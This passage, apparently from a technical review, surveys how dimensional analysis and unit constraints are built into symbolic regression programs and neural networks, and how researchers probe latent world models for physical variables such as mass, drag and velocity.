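Random choice under the unit rule did as well as a trained network without unit information. The best results required the rule, the unit information and the training together. The rule could also make results worse. On a formula for the density of dark matter around a galaxy, the network without unit information succeeded in every run, but adding the rule alone reduced this to 40 percent. Tenachi and colleagues explain that this formula is easy to find without help, and that the rule's restrictions slowed the search. The full program found one of the six formulas,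 which describes the orbits of stars, only after AI Feynman's splitting test had divided the data into two simpler problems.

### Units in a stronger search program

Bruneton measured the effect of enforcing units in a genetic program called QDSR. QDSR sorts formulas into a grid by their length and their numbers of constants, variables and functions, and keeps the best formula in each cell. This prevents one type of formula from taking over the population. When QDSR enforces units, every starting formula is dimensionally consistent, and the program swaps only branches of the same dimension.

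The third version in Bruneton's comparison also adds ready-made variables to the inputs, including dimensionless ratios, sums of squares, and squared distances such as (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)².

| Equations | No units | Units | Units and added variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 117 | 74.2% | 85.1% | 91.6% |
| 35 easy | 75.8% | 90.8% | 100% |
| 20 medium | 49% | 72% | 94.5% |
| 14 difficult | 12.8% | 31.4% | 30.7% |

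The remaining 48 equations were simple enough for the full program to solve every time. Using units added 11 percentage points overall and helped at each level of difficulty. The last column is harder to interpret by level because Bruneton assigned the levels according to how the full program performed.

All versions could try up to a million formulas in at most six hours. The available functions included the trigonometric and hyperbolic functions and their inverses. The full version ran ten times on each equation, and the other two ran five times. Bruneton also required the constants to be right, which is stricter than the rule in PhySO's test.

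Even without units, QDSR recovered 74.2 percent of the equations, while PhySO recovered 58.5 percent with units. The two tests differed slightly in their equations, allowed functions and scoring, but a better search method seems to matter at least as much as units. With 10 percent noise, the full version of QDSR recovered 79.4 percent, but it decided when to stop by refitting its best candidates to noise-free data, which a scientist with only noisy measurements could not do.

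### Whether dimensionless data lose useful constraints

Tenachi and colleagues argue that making the data dimensionless first, as AI Feynman does, discards useful information. In the original gravity problem, a program can add lengths only to lengths and squared lengths only to squared lengths, and the numerator must contain Gm₁m₂ to give a force. Once every variable is dimensionless, the program can also try m₂/m₁ − x₂/x₁, which subtracts a ratio of positions from a ratio of masses.

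But PhySO's rule also permits that formula. Both ratios are dimensionless, so a program can subtract one from the other and multiply the result by Gm₁²/x₁² to get a force. By the Buckingham Pi theorem, using the original variables with a unit rule allows exactly the same laws as using the dimensionless groups.

Converting to dimensionless variables changes the length of the formulas. If squaring counts as one symbol, the wrong formula shrinks from about 14 symbols to three, while the correct law shrinks only from 20 to 16. Since these programs favour short formulas, the conversion moves many wrong candidates ahead of the right one. In other problems it could do the opposite. For example, the law for the density of air at different heights contains exp(−mgx/(k_BT)), so the formula becomes very short if the program already has mgx/(k_BT) as a single variable.

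In *Enhancing Symbolic Regression and Universal Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Dimensional Analysis*, Podina, Darooneh and colleagues (2024) found that PySR recovered more equations when the data was first made dimensionless. They tested it on seven textbook equations with ten data points each. From the original data, PySR recovered only the law of gravity, with the distance between the bodies as an input. From the dimensionless data, it recovered five equations. A sixth, Coulomb's law, has only one dimensionless group, so the group's value followed directly from the data. For the seventh, an exponential decay, PySR found a close approximation with ten points and the exact equation with 100.

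They got similar results when one term of a differential equation was unknown. In a model of a growing cell population, the unknown term was AN²/(B² + N²), where N is the number of cells and A and B are constants. Dividing N by B and the whole term by A turns this into α²/(α² + 1), with α = N/B as the only variable. A neural network first estimated the values of the term, and PySR then searched for its formula. PySR found the dimensionless version, even with 10 percent noise, but not the original one. The same happened with a bead sliding on a rotating hoop. In a predator-prey model, PySR found neither version.

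These results do not directly contradict Tenachi and colleagues, because Podina and colleagues describe no unit rule for the searches on the original data. One formula that PySR returned for a falling body contained the exponential of a speed, which PhySO would have forbidden. The experiments therefore compare searches on dimensionless variables with searches that ignore units. A direct test would run the same search program, with the same number of attempts, on the original variables with a unit rule and on the dimensionless groups.

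Bruneton's results suggest that neither approach is enough for the nine-input gravity law. With units and the original variables, QDSR failed in all five runs. With the added variables it succeeded in all ten, because one of them was the squared distance between the bodies, which reduces the law to Gm₁m₂ divided by a single variable. That variable is not dimensionless. It helps because the force depends on the bodies' positions only through the distance between them. All six coordinates are lengths, so QDSR could not use units to tell which ones belong to the same axis and had to add all 15 ways of pairing them.

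### Language models that supply or learn units

All these programs need someone to state the units of each variable. So does the package for materials research that Gajera, Sotoudeh and colleagues (2026) describe in *DISCOVER*. It uses a software library to track the units of each expression and drops invalid expressions early. *DISCOVER* reports no recovery tests, so the benefit is unknown.

*InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) combines PySR with a language model that infers missing units from a description of the problem. The model then proposes dimensionally consistent formulas as starting points and suggests new variables, such as powers or sines of the inputs. After each search, it reviews the best formulas and revises its suggestions. InsightSR recovered 95 percent of 100 Feynman equations exactly.

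Ling and colleagues did not test the system with unit inference switched off, so the contribution of units to this score is unclear. The Feynman equations appear in many textbooks, so a language model that sees a description of the variables may remember the answer. A test with rearranged equations, such as the formula for relativistic energy solved for speed, makes recall harder. On this test, InsightSR's formulas stayed within 10 percent of the true value at every test point in 80 percent of cases, against 50 percent for the best earlier method. On the Feynman equations, the share of cases that met this standard fell from 97 percent without noise to 37 percent at a noise level of 0.05.

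Inferring units also introduces a new kind of error. If the model mistakes an angular frequency for an ordinary speed, a strict unit rule will exclude the correct law no matter how well it fits the data. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on accurate units when the description is ambiguous.

*SymbolicLM* (Yao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to write the formulas itself. The units come with the data. During training, the model proposes eight formulas for each problem, and a program scores them for structure and fit. A formula with inconsistent units scores zero, however well it fits. On the Feynman equations, the model found the correct form, ignoring the values of constants, in 58 percent of cases. Unlike PhySO's rule, the training reward makes inconsistent formulas less likely but doesn't exclude them, so the model's consistency is partly learned.

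### Evidence of discovery when every formula is consistent

Dimensionally consistent formulas are easy to produce. Yao and colleagues generated 160,000 of them to train SymbolicLM. They built random expressions and assigned physical quantities to the variables until the units agreed, without requiring the formulas to describe anything in nature.

A consistent formula can also fit real measurements well and still be wrong. Tenachi and colleagues ran PhySO on observations of supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness and redshift show how the universe has expanded. The standard theory gives

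H² = H₀²(Ωx³ + 1 − Ω),

where H is the expansion rate, H₀ is its present value, Ω is the share of matter in the universe, and x is one plus the redshift, so x = 1 today. PhySO generated this formula but ranked several simpler ones above it because they fitted better. One was H² = A² log x, where A is a constant with the units of H. Its units are correct, but the logarithm of 1 is zero, so according to this formula the universe is not expanding today. Tenachi and colleagues did not treat these formulas as discoveries. They pointed out that the data contain too many nearby supernovae and leave out other evidence, such as the cosmic microwave background.

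Exact recovery is much stronger evidence that a method works, but a nearly perfect fit does not guarantee it. Bruneton found formulas that matched the data almost to the limit of the computer's precision and were still wrong, often because they were long approximations of the true function. Ling and colleagues report a similar case with a simulated oscillator. The part of the true law that depends only on position x is

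0.8 sin x − 0.2x³ − x cos x,

and InsightSR found

sin x (0.075 − 0.275 cos x).

For small x, both are close to −0.2x + 0.17x³. The full formula's error was about 10⁻¹⁰ on data within the range used for the search, and more than a million times larger on data outside it.

Such failures can reveal a wrong formula even when nobody knows the right one. Tenachi and colleagues used both PhySO and an ordinary neural network to fit a swinging motion that gradually dies down. Both matched the data, but only PhySO's formula stayed accurate beyond the range of the data. It did so because it had the correct form, and a program without a unit rule would have predicted just as well if it had found the same formula. Researchers can measure exact recovery only on known laws, but they can test a proposed new law by using it to predict measurements outside the range used to find it.

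## Neural networks that work in dimensionless variables

A program that searches for formulas can reject one with the wrong units, but an ordinary neural network produces no formula to check. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. If the inputs are a mass, a length and a speed, and the weights are pure numbers, the first layer adds quantities with different units. Designers can avoid this by feeding the network only dimensionless inputs and restoring the units at the end.

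### Removing the units and restoring them

Villar and colleagues start from the set of all possible changes of units. Each change is a list of positive numbers, one for each base unit. Making two changes in a row multiplies their lists, and for every change another one reverses it. Mathematicians call such a set a group, in this case the scaling group. (The word has a different meaning in "dimensionless group".)

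The method has three steps:

1. Find products of powers of the inputs in which all units cancel.
2. Train a network, or any other kind of model, on the values of these products.
3. Multiply the model's output by a product of powers of the inputs that has the dimension of the desired answer.

Changing the units does not change the network's inputs, so its output stays the same, and the factor in step 3 changes exactly as the answer's dimension requires. This is true for any weights, even before training.

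For step 1, Villar and colleagues look for whole-number exponents, which also work for negative quantities such as a velocity to the left. Ordinary algebra can miss some dimensionless products with such exponents. Suppose the inputs are an area A and two lengths a and b. A program might return A/a² and A/b², but getting b/a from them requires square roots. Computing the Smith normal form, a standard procedure for matrices of whole numbers, avoids this problem. The procedure swaps rows or columns and subtracts whole multiples of one from another until every entry off the diagonal is zero.

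Here the dimensional matrix is a single row of length exponents, (2, 1, 1), for A, a and b. Swapping the first two columns gives (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the first column twice from the second and once from the third gives (1, 0, 0). The two zero columns correspond to the dimensionless products A/a² and b/a. Multiplying whole-number powers of these two gives every other dimensionless product with whole-number exponents.

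Step 3 fails if no product of the inputs has the right dimension, as with a pendulum's period when g is missing. Often several products would work. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k and natural length L, both kL² and mgL are energies. Either choice makes the model dimensionally consistent, but the two choices give the network different functions to learn. Villar and colleagues suggest training models with different choices and combining their predictions.

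### Errors inside and outside the training range

The weight on a spring also served as their first test. Its energy is

E = |p|²/(2m) + ½k(|q| − L)² − m g·q,

where p is the momentum, q is the position relative to the pivot, and g is the gravitational acceleration as a vector. Dividing by kL² gives

E/(kL²) = ½ |p|²/(mkL²) + ½(|q|/L − 1)² − m g·q/(kL²).

Multiplying out the square turns the right-hand side into a sum of five dimensionless terms with simple coefficients. Villar and colleagues listed all 187,500 products of powers that their rules allowed, with exponents up to 2. Only 286 were dimensionless. Linear regression on those 286 recovered the correct formula, in one version from 128 examples. When they added 500 randomly chosen products with units, the regression no longer found the right coefficients.

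They also tested emulators, which are fast learned substitutes for slow simulations. One predicted the motion of two weights connected by springs. Its network estimated the total energy, and the program computed the motion from the energy's derivatives. As an earlier section described, this emulator kept its accuracy when the researchers rescaled every input containing kilograms, while an ordinary network did not. This rescaling was passive, and the emulator's design guarantees that passive rescaling won't affect its accuracy.

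In a harder test, the masses, stiffnesses and spring lengths went up to 5. In training they had all been between 1 and 2, so the ratio of the two masses had never been above 2, but now it could reach 5. The dimensionless inputs therefore also lay outside their training range, and unit equivariance no longer guaranteed that accuracy would carry over from training. The average relative error, about 0.006 for both networks on familiar cases, rose to 0.044 for the dimensionless network and 0.19 for the ordinary one. The networks had the same number of inputs and parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

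The other emulator was a linear regression, trained on 1,000 simulations, that predicted how much vegetation survives after 200 days in a dry region, given rainfall, water loss and other conditions. Its inputs were either the original parameters or 12 dimensionless products, in both cases with their inverses and a constant. The mean squared error was 26.3 with the parameters and 12.6 with the products, which corresponds to typical errors of 5.1 and 3.5 grams per square metre. The test conditions came from the same range as the training data, so this gain did not depend on extrapolation. But a linear model of products can represent interactions between parameters that a linear model of the parameters cannot, so some of the gain may come from multiplying the inputs together. A comparison with products that have units would have shown how much.

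The theoretical case that building in a symmetry improves accuracy is weaker for units than for other symmetries. For rotations, averaging a model over all orientations provably never raises its expected error if the true function doesn't depend on orientation and all orientations are equally likely in the data. This theorem doesn't extend to units, because scale factors range from zero to infinity and no probability distribution weights them all equally. Villar and colleagues argue more simply that a dimensionless model has fewer inputs and can represent fewer functions, and that the functions it excludes are all wrong.

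### BuckiNet: learning the exponents

The Smith normal form picks one set of dimensionless groups without looking at the data. Bakarji and colleagues let the network choose instead. In their design, BuckiNet, the first layer takes the logarithm of each input, forms weighted sums and exponentiates the results. Since

exp(w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …) = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · …,

the layer's weights are the exponents of a product of powers. Later layers turn these products into a prediction. Training minimises

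prediction error + λ‖DΦ‖ + penalties on large or numerous exponents,

where Φ is the matrix of exponents and D is the dimensional matrix. The middle term is zero when every product is dimensionless. It is a penalty, so the network only approximately satisfies the constraint, unlike Villar and colleagues' models.

Bakarji and colleagues tried BuckiNet on a bead of mass m that slides along a rotating hoop of radius R, with gravity g, damping b and rotation rate ω. They simulated 3,000 cases. Textbooks describe this system with two groups, Rω²/g and m²gR/b², and the network came close to both:

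| Exponent of | m | R | b | g | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rω²/g | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| First learned group | 0.001 | 1 | 0.000 | −0.997 | 1.990 |
| m²gR/b² | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second learned group | 1.991 | 1 | −1.990 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The small deviations in the exponents leave some units uncancelled, so measuring time in hours instead of seconds would change the value of the first learned group by about 3 percent. Rounding the exponents removes the error.

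The match also depended on the network's settings. With some settings, BuckiNet returned one of the textbook groups multiplied by a power of mg/(ωb). This factor is dimensionless because it equals the square root of the ratio of the second textbook group to the first, so these results were still valid descriptions in different coordinates. Bakarji and colleagues call them suboptimal and report that a search over settings consistently recovered the textbook pair.

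In a simpler experiment, Bakarji and colleagues left out the unit penalty. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's angle from its length, its mass, gravity and the time. The first layer could form only a single product of powers of these inputs, and training produced gt²/L. The network learned dimensional consistency without any information about units, but the design helped a great deal, because the network was limited to one product and the angle depended on the inputs only through gt²/L. They do not expect this to work in general, particularly with more variables.

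Two other methods in the same paper enforce the constraint exactly. One searches only among dimensionless products and uses a flexible curve to predict the output. From 100 points in a smooth flow over a flat plate, it found yU^0.51/(x^0.49 ν^0.51), where y is the distance from the plate, x the distance along it, U the speed of the stream and ν the kinematic viscosity. The exact exponents of U, x and ν are all one half. The other method searches for a short differential equation whose coefficients are dimensionless groups. For a fluid heated from below, it selected the inverse of the Rayleigh number, which compares buoyancy with the effects that resist it. The task was easy because the researchers had run the simulations in dimensionless form, varied only the Rayleigh number, and assigned units afterwards.

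Negative inputs have no real logarithm. Bakarji and colleagues suggest shifting such data until all values are positive, but shifting a quantity with units introduces a new dimensional constant of arbitrary size.

### Applying units during or after the search

Xiao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Data-Driven Framework for Efficient Scientific Discovery*, also combine inputs into products of powers, then fit a polynomial in those products. Their program, FIND, can apply the unit constraint during its search or only afterwards, by giving the fitted constants whatever units make the equation consistent.

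The two settings gave different results for the masses of the solar system's planets. The inputs were diameter d, density ρ, surface gravity g, escape velocity v and length of day t. With the constraint applied during the search, FIND returned m = 0.49d³ρ, close to the formula for a sphere, which has a coefficient of π/6 (about 0.52). With the constraint applied afterwards, it returned three formulas, each a constant times dv², d²g or v²/t².

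The first two formulas are correct laws. The fitted constant in the first, 3.75 × 10⁹, equals 1/(4G) in SI units. The stricter setting could not have found either law, because G was not among the inputs. The third formula has no known derivation, although it fits with an R² of 0.9999. Xiao and colleagues found that it works for the large outer planets but less well for small ones, and suggest it deserves further study. For Earth it gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ kilograms, nearly twice the true mass. An error of that size hardly lowers R² in a dataset that includes Jupiter, which is more than 300 times as massive as Earth. The formula is probably a coincidence, and the lenient rule for constants allowed it along with the two correct laws.

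The stricter setting was faster. When the output was the diameter, it needed 80 search steps instead of 464, and six once the program had also narrowed the inputs.

### Why gradients can rank groups inconsistently

Choosing among dimensionless groups requires a measure of how much each one matters. One method, active subspaces, uses gradients to rank directions by how steeply the output changes along them. Cheng and colleagues object that this ranking depends on how the groups are written.

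Suppose the true law is y = Π₁²Π₂³. Taking logarithms gives

log y = 2 log Π₁ + 3 log Π₂,

so the slope is steeper for Π₂. But Π₂² is an equally good dimensionless group. If we call it Σ, the same law becomes

log y = 2 log Π₁ + 1.5 log Σ,

and now Π₁ comes first. Neither the data nor the physics has changed.

Mutual information avoids this. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. If Π₂ is positive, it can be recovered from Π₂², so both have the same mutual information with y. Mutual information is defined as I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where the entropy H measures uncertainty. Replacing X with a smooth one-to-one function f(X) adds the average of log |f′(X)| to both H(X) and H(X, Y), so the additions cancel.

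The result is exact for the true mutual information. In practice, a program has to estimate it from a limited number of samples, by measuring distances between neighbouring points or sorting the points into bins, and both methods depend on how the group is written.

### AI Buckingham and the magnetic duct

AI Buckingham, a system by Cheng and colleagues, uses mutual information to choose dimensionless groups. A language model reads a description of the problem, assigns a dimension to each quantity and plans the analysis. Fixed programs then do the calculations.

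In the duct flow mentioned earlier, the inputs are the side of the duct h, the fluid's viscosity μ, density ρ and electrical resistivity η, the pressure gradient dp/dx and the magnetic field B. The output is the mean speed u in dimensionless form, u* = uρh/μ. The two dimensionless groups are

Π₁ = h³ρ(dp/dx)/μ² and Π₂ = hB/√(μη).

Every other dimensionless product of the inputs has the form Π₁ᵃΠ₂ᵇ. The program varied a and b to maximise the estimated mutual information with u*, and arrived at a = 0.705 and b = −0.011. Multiplying this out and dividing all the exponents by that of h gives:

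| h | ρ | dp/dx | μ | η | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.335 | 0.335 | −0.668 | 0.003 | −0.005 |

This single group had an estimated mutual information of 3.556 with u*. Allowing a second group raised the estimate only to 3.557, so the program kept one. It then tried dropping the quantities with exponents below 0.05, η and B, and repeated the search. The estimate fell slightly, to 3.483, and the program kept the simpler version.

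The four remaining quantities involve only mass, length and time, so the rank is now 3 and a single group is left, apart from its powers. The program rounded the exponents and reported

h ρ^(1/3) (dp/dx)^(1/3) / μ^(2/3).

The cube of this expression is h³ρ(dp/dx)/μ², the group that governs ordinary viscous flow through a duct.

Much of this answer came from the units. The program learned from the data that it could leave out the resistivity η and the magnetic field B, and dimensional analysis alone then fixed the ratios of all the exponents. The duct was 1 metre wide in all 483 simulations, so the data contained no information about the effect of h.

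Even that conclusion is rough, because u* varied from about 5 to 48,000 across the simulations. A magnetic field that changed the speed by 10 percent would hardly affect the mutual information over that range, though an engineer might care about the change. The estimate of mutual information is also imprecise. Rounding the exponents lowered it from 3.483 to 3.394, although both versions were powers of the same group and therefore have the same true mutual information with u*.

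### Exponents that units cannot supply

Data contribute more in some of the other nine cases. One uses 414 measurements of friction in pipes roughened with sand. The inputs form two dimensionless groups, the Reynolds number Re and the ratio r/D of grain size to pipe diameter. Dimensional analysis shows only that the friction factor f depends on both, and it cannot determine the exponents in the relation that AI Buckingham found. The measurements fall onto one curve if f · Re^(1/4) is plotted against Re^(3/5)(r/D)^(4/5). The physicist Nigel Goldenfeld had derived the combination Re^(3/4)(r/D) from a theory of turbulence, and the second expression is that combination raised to the power 4/5.

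Cheng and colleagues also applied AI Buckingham to the drag of rough surfaces, which engineers predict from seven statistics such as average height and slope. Three of the seven are lengths and the rest are already dimensionless, so units constrain the answer very little. AI Buckingham constructed two new dimensionless groups from data on 104 surfaces, and a model using only these groups predicted the surfaces' effective roughness better than one using all seven statistics. Cheng and colleagues fitted both models to 83 surfaces and tested them on the other 21. But they had used all 104 to find the groups, so the test surfaces had already influenced the choice of inputs.

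The system can also divide the data into regimes with different dimensionless groups. It was tested on 1,200 examples of pipe flow, generated from one formula for slow flow and another for turbulent flow, and it recovered the division. It selected the Reynolds number for slow flow and relative roughness for turbulent flow. Adding a second group for turbulent flow raised the estimated mutual information from 2.36 to 2.73, but this gain was below the system's threshold, so it kept only one. The formula for turbulent flow also contains the Reynolds number, so using relative roughness alone is a simplification.

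All these searches cover only products of powers, so they cannot find a variable that is a sum, such as the squared distance between two bodies.

### How reliably language models assign dimensions

If the language model assigns a wrong dimension, the rest of the analysis will be consistent with the wrong units. Cheng and colleagues tested three models on their ten cases, with 200 trials per model. Half of the prompts named every quantity, and half replaced one name with a description. A trial succeeded if the model identified the right quantities, gave all their dimensions correctly, and passed a review. GPT-5 mini reviewed every answer against entries from a database of 247 physical quantities. If an answer failed the review, the tested model could revise it once.

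| Model | Success at first | Success after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

All three are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. But the ten cases are mostly well-known problems, and an unfamiliar experiment might be harder.

Some mistakes were crude, such as when GPT-4o mini gave a temperature difference the dimension of time, perhaps because both often have the symbol T. Two of the models made subtler mistakes with the integral of squared speed over a distance, in some cases forgetting that integrating adds a factor of length. The reviewer also made errors. In the rough-surface case, every first answer had the right dimensions, but six trials failed because of problems with the reviewer's corrections or the entries it cited.

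In the magnetic duct, GPT-5 mini at first mistook η, the electrical resistivity, for magnetic diffusivity, which has dimension L²T⁻¹. The database entry led to a correction. Without that correction, the magnetic field would have been the only quantity whose dimensions included electric current. No other quantity could have cancelled the current, so the field would have dropped out of every dimensionless group before the program processed any data. The final answer would probably have been the same, since the field had little effect in these simulations, and nobody would have had reason to notice the mistake.

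### Checking dimensions while a network runs

Designers can also make mistakes when coding a network, and *Phlower* (Sakamoto, 2025) presents a library that catches some of them. It extends PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks, by labelling each array of numbers with seven exponents, one for each base dimension in the International System of Units. Multiplying a mass by a squared speed gives an array labelled with the dimensions of energy. Adding a pressure to a velocity, or the plain number 5 to a pressure, stops the program with an error.

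One use is in physics-informed networks, which learn partly from a penalty for violating a known equation. If a programmer leaves a density out of one term, the terms no longer have the same dimension, and the library reports the mismatch. An ordinary test run might not reveal the error, because the network would still train.

Phlower tracks dimensions but does not convert units, so it would accept the sum of a length in metres and a length in feet. It also relies on the labels the programmer enters. The checks slow the program down, and some advanced PyTorch features need adapting. *Phlower* reports no accuracy measurements, and there is no reason to expect the checks to improve the accuracy of a network whose code was already correct.

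### What the designer has to supply

All of these methods except BuckiNet without its penalty need a list of quantities with known dimensions. No such list exists for many learned models. Villar and colleagues give the example of image recognition, where every input is a pixel brightness in the same units and nobody has specified which physical quantities matter. The same is true of a model that learns from video. Designers can build units equivariance into an emulator for a known kind of simulation, but not so easily into a world model that has to learn which quantities to measure.

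Where a list does exist, it may be incomplete, as when Planck's constant h was missing from the earlier example of light from a hot body. The other four quantities (wavelength λ, temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k) form no dimensionless group, so a units-equivariant network would receive no informative input at all. It could only adjust a constant factor in front of ckT/λ⁴, and more data or a larger network would make no difference. Adding h creates one group, x = hc/(λkT), and the correct law becomes

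intensity = (ckT/λ⁴) · 2x/(eˣ − 1).

For green light from a body as hot as the Sun's surface, x is about 5, and the formula that fits long wavelengths, 2ckT/λ⁴, gives an intensity nearly 30 times too high. An ordinary network trained on the same measurements without a unit constraint could at least have fitted the curve.

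## Whether a model's internal variables behave like physical quantities

When a model learns from raw observations, without a list of quantities, researchers have to work out afterwards what its latent variables represent.

### Early attempts to find physical variables

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built SciNet, a network that must pass everything it learns about a system through a few numbers, called latent variables. An encoder compresses the observations into these variables. A decoder takes them and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time, and returns an answer. In most of the experiments the decoder doesn't receive the original observations, and in some of them training also pushes the latent variables to be statistically independent.

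SciNet represented two physical systems with the quantities a textbook would use. Given 50 successive positions of a damped pendulum, it stored the frequency in one latent variable and the damping factor in another, and left the third at zero. For two colliding particles, it used their total angular momentum.

In another experiment, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and its two latent variables could change only by a fixed amount each week. Each variable became a weighted sum of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Because the simulated orbits were circular, both of these angles, and any weighted sum of them, grew by a fixed amount each week. The restriction therefore led SciNet to a Sun-centred description without separating the two planets. A dimensional check could not detect this mixture, because both angles are dimensionless.

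Iten and colleagues point out that their results assume the underlying parameters vary independently in the training data. If strongly damped pendulums tended to swing faster, SciNet would have less need to store damping and frequency separately.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, began by using video to work out how many variables a system needs. A follow-up, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), describes the procedure. One network compresses the frames into a long list of numbers, and an algorithm uses the distances between neighbouring points to estimate how many of those numbers can vary independently. For example, doubling the search radius gives four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid volume. A second network then compresses the list to the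 estimated number of variables.

For a double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from the end of another, the program counted four variables. That is correct, since two angles and two angular velocities describe the pendulum's state. Two of the learned variables resembled the angles of the arms, according to IFLScience. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but Chen told Columbia Engineering that "nothing seemed to match perfectly". The program also counted eight variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a flame, ScienceAlert reported, but nobody knows the correct number for these systems.

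A model can predict well without using familiar variables. Any smooth, reversible recoding of the two angles and two velocities gives four other numbers that contain the same information. The number of variables also doesn't reveal their dimensions, since four lengths would give the same count. The 2024 follow-up narrows the search to variables that change smoothly over time, but *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) still describes finding state variables as a challenging task.

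### What a probe can show

Researchers now usually use a probe to look for a known quantity. They fit the probe to internal states recorded from the frozen world model, then measure how well it predicts the quantity in new situations. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the latent variables, plus a constant. A nonlinear probe can undo more complicated encodings, but may also do part of the computation itself.

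Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used both kinds. LeWorldModel converts each video frame into a list of numbers and predicts the list for the next frame from the current one and the action taken. Its training also pushes the numbers towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which prevents the model from giving every frame the same numbers. The probes reached these correlations with the true values in two simulated tasks, one in which an agent pushes a block and one in which a robot arm moves a cube:

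| Quantity | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the block | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Angle of the block | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| Position of the robot's hand | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Velocity of the robot's joints | 0.095 | 0.386 |

The encoder processes one frame at a time, and a single frame shows where a joint is but not how fast it is moving. Some information about velocity was probably still available, because the robot tends to move quickly in certain poses. DINO-WM, a rival model that uses an image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images, reached 0.763 with a linear probe.

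A model may also fail to use a quantity that a probe can read. In a third task, an agent must navigate from one room to another. A linear probe read the agent's position from LeWorldModel with a correlation of 0.996 and from DINO-WM with a correlation of 0.824, yet DINO-WM was better at reaching the goal. Maes and colleagues suggest that the problem was in LeWorldModel's predictions or planning procedure rather than its representation.

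### Mass, drag and stiffness in PokeWorld

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, tested separately whether a probe can read a quantity from a model and whether the model's predictions depend on it. In their simulation, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness change between episodes while its appearance stays the same. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's speed. Drag, γ, makes the speed of a gliding object fall as e^(−γt), so γ has dimension T⁻¹. Stiffness determines how sharply the force peaks on contact, but hardly affects the motion.

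They trained several models on 4,000 episodes, varying which sensors each model received and which it had to predict. For comparison, they also trained a network directly to estimate each property from the sensor data. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²) in episodes with contact. A linear probe produced the first three rows:

| | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model receives video only | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
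| Model also receives touch and finger motion | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Model receives and predicts touch and finger motion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Network trained to estimate the property | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Requiring the model to predict touch made stiffness readable, but giving it touch data did not. A model that predicted touch without receiving touch data still reached 0.43. Predicting touch matters because stiffness has almost no effect on future video frames, so a model that predicts only those frames gains little by tracking stiffness.

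Drag was hard to read during contact, partly because it shows mainly when an object glides freely. On free glides, the directly trained network recovered drag almost exactly. The probe was more accurate on free glides than during contact, but still much less accurate than the network. The model's predictions nevertheless depended on drag. Tan, Xu and colleagues measured how much the predicted gliding distance changed with drag and divided this by the true change in the simulator. A model that ignored drag would score 0, and one that responded to it correctly would score 1. The model that received and predicted all the sensor data scored 1.04, although it tended to predict glides that were too short.

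Another model showed the opposite pattern. It received the object's position and velocity, and extra training targets made the object's hidden properties easier to read from the model. A probe could read drag from the model almost perfectly on free glides, but the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

The extra targets had a similar effect for mass. They raised the probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48 at the start of a push, but the predicted effect of the push depended on mass only 23 percent as strongly as in the simulator. Tan, Xu and colleagues then froze this model's internal state and trained a new output network on the difference that a push makes. Its error was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for an output network trained to predict future latent states. The internal state therefore contained useful information that the output network did not learn to use under the usual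 training objective.

Experiments on recordings of real robots show why a probe's result needs a baseline. A probe recovered the current force from an untrained network with an R² of 0.91, because force was one of the network's inputs. Training the network to predict only visual features reduced the R² to −0.16, while training it to predict force and pose as well kept it at 0.88.

These models had about five million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Testing a model's predictions directly avoids the main weakness of probes. The next section describes such a test on a transformer trained on orbits.

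### Whether the internal state evolves correctly

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a faithful world model by two conditions. Different physical states must have different latent states, and the model's prediction must match what it would infer by observing the result:

predict(encode(state now), action) = encode(state one step later).

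This has the same form as units equivariance, with a step in time instead of a change of units. The test compares the latent state a model predicts many steps ahead with the latent state it infers from the real observations. The R² between the two is called latent rollout consistency.

The tests covered three well-known models, LeWorldModel, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a two-jointed arm. High reward did not require consistent predictions. On the cart and pole, TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 878 when it received the true physical state, and its consistency after 30 steps was 83 percent. A version that received one image and the starting velocities earned 865, but its consistency was only 5 percent. Its learned controller could solve the task without accurate long-range predictions.

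Position was again easier to read than velocity. A nonlinear probe's error was mostly 0 to 7 percent of chance level for positions and 3 to 22 percent for velocities. Supplying the true velocities improved LeWorldModel's predictions, cutting the velocity error from about 10 percent to 1.3 percent, but the reward for controlling the cart rose only from 151 to 178. With the full physical state as input, the reward was 757.

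Some of the difficulty comes from how the information is encoded. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of the cart and pole through up to three layers of a reversible nonlinear function before giving it to LeWorldModel. This preserved all the information, but the model solved the task only when they used one layer or none.

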